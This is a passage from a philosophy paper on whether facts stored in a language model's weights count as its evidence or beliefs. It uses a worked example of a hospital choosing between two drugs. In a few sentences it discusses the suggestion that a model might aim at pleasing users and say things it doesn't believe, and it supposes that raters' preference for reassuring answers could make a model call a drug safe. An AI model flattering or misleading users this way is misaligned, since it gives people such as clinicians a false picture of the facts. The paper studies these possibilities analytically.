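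These suggestions allow a definition of having evidence that doesn't mention belief. A system has a piece of information as evidence about a question if it stores the information and can, under certain conditions, use it to produce its answer. A dictionary stores information but doesn't answer questions, so it has no evidence. The narrow, moderate and wide views differ only in the conditions they set. On the narrow view, the information must already be active. On the moderate view, the system must be able to activate it by considering the question. On the wide view, storage is enough.

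A drawback of the definition is that "should" may mean no more for a model than it does for a thermostat. When we say that a thermostat should have switched on the heating, we aren't accusing it of being unreasonable. Hofweber and colleagues also say that it is still unclear what evidence would be for a language model, since people get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others. But when a patient will get one of two drugs, we can ask which one the model's information supports without first deciding whether the model has a mind. Below, we assume only that the information a model has can support some answers better than others.

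### Facts recalled directly

A physician who would immediately tell a nurse that two drugs interact already believes that they do. A model that passes all four of Calderon and colleagues' questions without thinking is in a similar position, since it gives the fact however someone asks for it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such facts are also useful in long answers, where a model has to include information nobody asked for. Their questions don't test this, but Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim about baking affected a model's code for a smart oven. A fact in the weights can therefore affect what a model does in some of the ways that a standing belief affects what a person does.

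Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs. If so, the information that lasts between conversations belongs to no single agent, and it is hard to call it anyone's standing belief. They also suggest that the model might instead have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. A fact that a model recalls with different wordings and in both directions largely avoids the problem of instability. A fact that it recalls in only one direction is more like the name that Elga and Rayo's Jack can't produce from an apartment number.

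As Frise argues in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, human memory doesn't store information as believed. Networks may therefore be more like people because their weights hold facts, novels, jokes and mistakes without marking which are true. People and networks differ more importantly in how well they can check what they retrieve. A person can often tell that she only imagined something, whereas Slocum and colleagues found almost no sign that models had marked plausible false claims as coming from a bad source.

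There is a strong case that facts a model recalls directly count as evidence, on any view except the narrow one. The case for calling them beliefs is only moderate, though it is stronger for models whose developers rewarded truthful answers.

The comparison with standing belief works better for information that a system keeps outside its weights. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files of plans and observations. One experiment placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a "memory stream" of sentences about what it had observed, and used a language model to rate their importance and pick out the relevant ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in this stream are the best candidates for the agent's beliefs. The agent can add sentences as it learns, so Helton's argument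 is less of a problem here. These agents resemble Otto, with a file in place of his notebook. But if an agent doesn't pick out the sentence about a drug interaction, that sentence has no more effect on its plans than the physician's unrecalled warning has on hers.

### Facts recalled only with thinking

McCain's test, what a person is disposed to bring to mind on reflection, applies well to a model that recalls a fact only when it thinks first. Without being given a hint, the model writes about the question until something it has written brings out the fact, much as the physician might run through what she knows about a drug until she remembers the warning.

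A model can't always control whether it reflects, however. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off in some models by setting the thinking budget to zero. A model with this setting is like Hal, who remembers his visits to Nashville if someone asks where his sister lives but can't consider the question unprompted. Perrine weakened McCain's rule to cover Hal, and the weaker rule also covers the model, since it could recall the fact if someone turned thinking on. If the physician using the model turned thinking off to save time, we might blame her for a bad answer, but the model's evidence could still support a better one.

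Models also make it possible to measure a disposition. A person's memory changes when she uses it. Recalling one thing can make related things harder to recall, and the recalled memory is stored again, possibly with changes. A model's weights are the same on the eighth attempt as on the first, so eight attempts give a fair, if rough, estimate of how often it recalls a fact. McCain then needs to set a threshold for how often is enough. Calderon and colleagues require success more than half the time, which they call a natural threshold, and find that their results don't depend much on this choice. Perrine requires only an ability, and a basketball player who makes a quarter of her free throws is able to make one. A model that recalls a warning in two of eight attempts therefore seems to have the ability that Perrine's rule requires, but not the disposition that McCain's does.

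The closest human precedent for a model's stored information is the moderate view, applied to facts the model recalls only with thinking. If a physician's evidence includes what she would remember on reflection, it is hard to see why a model's shouldn't, provided that its answers can be reasonable at all. Someone who prefers the narrow view for people will reject both claims, and the model's case is no new reason to accept them.

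### Retrieving a fact and working it out

Goldman's train passenger could learn about the landscape by opening his eyes, but he doesn't yet have that information as evidence. Frise points out that the passenger has never possessed it. A model that would find the interaction by searching the web is in the same position, even if the search takes only a second. When a model thinks without tools, everything it writes comes from its weights and the user's question, so its position is different. The passenger is therefore a good precedent for excluding information a model could look up, but not information it could retrieve by thinking.

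Thinking can still produce a fact that the model hasn't stored. Suppose the weights hold no warning about the two medicines but hold the facts about the liver enzyme that connects them. The model may infer from these facts that the medicines interact. Frise describes a similar case in which Gil isn't disposed to recall that he swam in the Gulf of Mexico. Gil would recall that he swam at a beach in Pensacola and that Pensacola's beaches are on the Gulf, and would automatically conclude that he swam in the Gulf. Frise thinks that being disposed to recall these two facts justifies Gil in believing that conclusion.

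Gil already has the two facts about Pensacola, and they support the conclusion before he draws it. This is true even if, as Perrine might object, a disposition to form a piece of evidence isn't itself evidence. The same goes for a model that stores the facts about the enzyme, at least if the connection is simple. So we can sometimes decide whether the model's evidence supports an answer without knowing whether thinking retrieved the answer or worked it out.

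We may need to know whether a model encoded an answer or inferred it to decide how strongly its evidence supports that answer. A warning based on a large trial could justify a 30% chance of an interaction, while two general facts about an enzyme might justify only 5%. Calderon and colleagues consider answers less reliable when a model gives them with thinking but hasn't encoded them, since some may be educated guesses. They warn that relying on such answers may encourage hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

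### Facts that need part of the answer

Sok and colleagues' models often gave the right answer only after receiving its first token. This is closer to the case of Fargo, who recalls his childhood telephone number when someone states it and asks whether it was his, than to Sara's memory of a rainy day. Asking and reflecting fail in Sara's case too, but she would need years of therapy to recover the memory, and therapy wouldn't tell her anything about the weather, whereas the token takes no effort and gives away part of the answer.

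Fargo also resembles the models in another result from Calderon and colleagues. Models were worse at reversed questions than at direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list. In a hospital, a model that had never mentioned the interaction might confirm it if a pharmacist's checklist named drug A next to the patient's other medicine. Naming drug A reveals part of the answer to "Which drugs interact with this medicine?" but not the answer to "Do these two interact?"

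The physician can't rely on getting the right first token, because anyone who could supply it would probably know the answer already. The model can't easily supply it either, since its own confidence is a poor guide to the right start. On the moderate view, information that a model can use only with this help isn't part of its evidence, and this verdict is fairly secure. It is much less certain that every such fact was already stored in the weights. Sok and colleagues' test with right and wrong starts suggests that the models had stored the answers to only a fraction of the questions.

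The wide view counts as evidence any of these facts that the weights do hold, which makes an objection to the view easier to see. Frise cites psychological research suggesting that people forget very little of what enters long-term memory, and one pair of researchers who think it stays there "essentially forever". If so, a rule that counts whatever someone has learned and not forgotten would credit people with a huge amount of evidence they can't use. It would also credit a model with every fact it encodes but can't recall, even for questions it would get wrong every time.

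### Training documents and forgotten evidence

Sally, who has forgotten where she read about broccoli, had reason to trust her newspaper when she formed her belief, so preservationists can say that her memory has kept a justification. A model that has learned about an interaction from a medical journal but can't name the journal is in a similar position only if it once had the journal article as evidence.

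When a network trains on a passage from a journal, its activations briefly carry information about the passage, perhaps including the journal's name. But the training program adjusts the weights without the network first assessing whether the journal is trustworthy, and it would use the same procedure for a tabloid. Hofweber and colleagues say that when developers change a model's beliefs by training or editing it, the change is an external modification and not a rational process for the model itself.

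A defender of the comparison with Sally could point out that much human learning is also automatic. A child doesn't assess her parents' reliability before believing them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that a model learned a little more from a source with a good record, so a source's reliability can affect training. But preservationism applies only if there was a justified belief at the start, and a slightly stronger effect on the weights doesn't show that there was one. On present evidence, preservationism doesn't apply to what a model learns in training. It might apply to a language agent that reads a report, has grounds to trust it, records the conclusion in its memory stream and later deletes the report.

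Synchronic views don't require such a history. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model's states aim at truth, they ought to be consistent with one another however they came about. Conee and Feldman allow that a disposition to recollect something can justify believing it, even if the disposition came from a brain malfunction or tampering. A newly released model is therefore more like Frise's Vic than Sally. Vic, another newly created twin, never had any evidence to forget but seems justified in many of his beliefs.

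The comparison with Vic has its own weakness. Conee and Feldman have in mind a disposition to recall something *as known*, which includes an experience of consciously knowing it, and nobody has shown that language models have such experiences. Replacing the experience with a high probability for the answer would create a new theory. McGrath's conservatism requires only that the belief is already there. If a model has beliefs, this view would give default support even to a belief that cakes should bake at 450°F, at least until the model had what it needed to recognize the error.

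Frise's case of Desi shows another danger in ignoring where a belief comes from. Desi remembers her trustworthy brother telling her that fairies exist, but she believes in them only because she wants to. Frise objects that conservatism counts her belief as justified as long as she can't tell that it rests on a wish. Similarly, if raters preferred reassuring answers about drug safety, their approval could be why a model calls a drug safe, even if its weights also hold good reasons to say so.

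Details that the weights no longer store don't count as the model's evidence under any of these theories. If the weights store the interaction but not the finding about patients over seventy, the model has nothing that supports extra caution for an eighty-year-old. A developer who still has the article could look up the finding, but the model would have that evidence only if someone gave it the article.

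### Lost warnings and forgotten defeat

Slocum and colleagues' models kept plausible false claims from their training documents, although every document began with a warning that it was false. This resembles forgotten defeat, but there may have been no period in training when the models had the defeater and should have given up the claim, because the warning and the claim arrived together and the same process adjusted the weights for both. Someone who forgets hearing that the boxes have gone from the basement had that defeater for a while, and should have stopped believing then that the boxes were there.

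The sleeper effect, in which people retain a claim after their distrust of its source fades, is a better comparison. But those people discount the claim at first, and it isn't clear that the models ever did.

It is also uncertain whether the models had lost the warning. Researchers could test this by giving a model the start of a training document that contained the warning and seeing whether it reproduced the rest. If it reproduced the warning, the warning would still be in the weights. The model would then resemble the physician who has stored a fact about drug A but doesn't recall it, and the same question would arise as for any other stored fact, namely whether it is evidence while it goes unrecalled. If no test could bring the warning back, forgotten defeat would be a somewhat better precedent.

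Even then, the precedent would be weak. Goldman and Senor object that the person should have given up the belief earlier, but a model in training cannot refuse an adjustment to its weights. Their argument is a reason to criticise developers who train a model on documents they know to be false, but it doesn't establish what probability the model's present information supports.

### The drug choice for a model

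Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend drug A or drug B. The model's weights store a warning about drug A, and the model can reproduce the warning when given the start of the original report. As in the physician's case, the estimated chance of an interaction is 2% without the warning and 30% with it. When someone asks whether there is anything to worry about, the model gives the warning in two of eight answers without thinking and in seven of eight with thinking. It then recommends a drug.

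Drug A is worth 7.8 if the chance of an interaction is 2% and −23 if it is 30%, while drug B is always worth 6. The table shows which drug to choose under each view. In the table, the warning counts as active whenever the model writes it down, although activations can contain information that never appears in the text.

| View of evidence | When the model answers directly | When the model thinks first |
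|---|---|---|
| Narrow | B in two answers (6 against −23), A in six (7.8 against 6) | B in seven answers, A in one |
| Moderate (McCain), if thinking counts as reflection | B in all eight | B in all eight |
| Moderate (McCain), if a direct answer already counts as reflection | B in two answers, A in six | B in all eight |
| Moderate (Perrine's last version) | B in all eight | B in all eight |
| Recollection (Conee and Feldman, 2011) | B in all eight, if training counts as learning and failures to recall don't defeat the warning | The same |
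| Wide | B in all eight | B in all eight |
| Knowledge (Williamson) | B in all eight, but only if the model knows about the warning | The same |

On the narrow view, the model's evidence supports different drugs on different attempts, even though its weights are the same. On most of the other views, its evidence supports drug B even when it recommends drug A, so that recommendation is a mistake given its own evidence. If thinking is off, McCain's verdict depends on whether answering directly already involves reflection. He had no reason to consider this question because he was writing about people.

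The hospital can use the recall rate without choosing among these views. Someone who has seen the warning values drug A at −23 and drug B at 6. If the model recommends B when it recalls the warning and A otherwise, the average value of its direct answers is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 23, or about −15.8. With thinking, the average is 0.875 × 6 − 0.125 × 23, or about 2.4. Thinking therefore adds about 18 for each patient whose medicine has such a warning. If 5.6% of patients take such a medicine and the model never invents a warning, the average gain across all patients is about 1.

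This calculation uses the recall rate as the chance that the model will produce the warning. Using it as the chance that the drugs interact would be a mistake. The weights and the world are the same with and without thinking, so the chance of an interaction can't be 25% in one case and 87.5% in the other. If the warning supports a 30% chance of an interaction, recalling it more often doesn't raise that chance.

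Hofweber and colleagues derive a model's credence from how likely it is to give certain answers. They ask it whether a proposition is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes, and divide that by the total probability of its saying yes or no. If a model has a 20% chance of saying yes, a 60% chance of saying no and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its credence is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. This is a reasonable way to measure how confident a model is, though Hofweber and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work for a model that lies. But suppose a model says yes twice and no six times, then says yes seven times and no once after thinking. The method gives 25% for the first set of answers and 87.5% for the second, but it doesn't determine which is the model's credence. Either number may also differ from the credence that the model's evidence supports.

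A person who sees the model's answer has a different question, which is how much it should change her mind. That depends on how often the model reports a warning when none exists. Suppose the physician starts out 5.6% confident that a real warning exists, and puts the chance of an interaction at 30% if it does and about 0.3% if it doesn't. She asks the model once, with thinking on, and it reports a warning, as it would in seven of eight cases where a real one exists.

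If the model invents a warning in one of eight cases where there is none, her confidence that the warning is real should rise to

(0.056 × 0.875) ÷ (0.056 × 0.875 + 0.944 × 0.125) ≈ 29%

The chance of an interaction is then about 9%, which makes drug A worth almost nothing and drug B clearly better. If the model invents a warning in half of such cases, her confidence rises only to about 9%. The chance of an interaction is then about 3.1%, just below the point where the drugs are equally good, so drug A, worth about 6.6, is still slightly better. The model recalls real warnings equally often in both cases, so the hospital would also have to test the model on pairs of medicines known not to interact.
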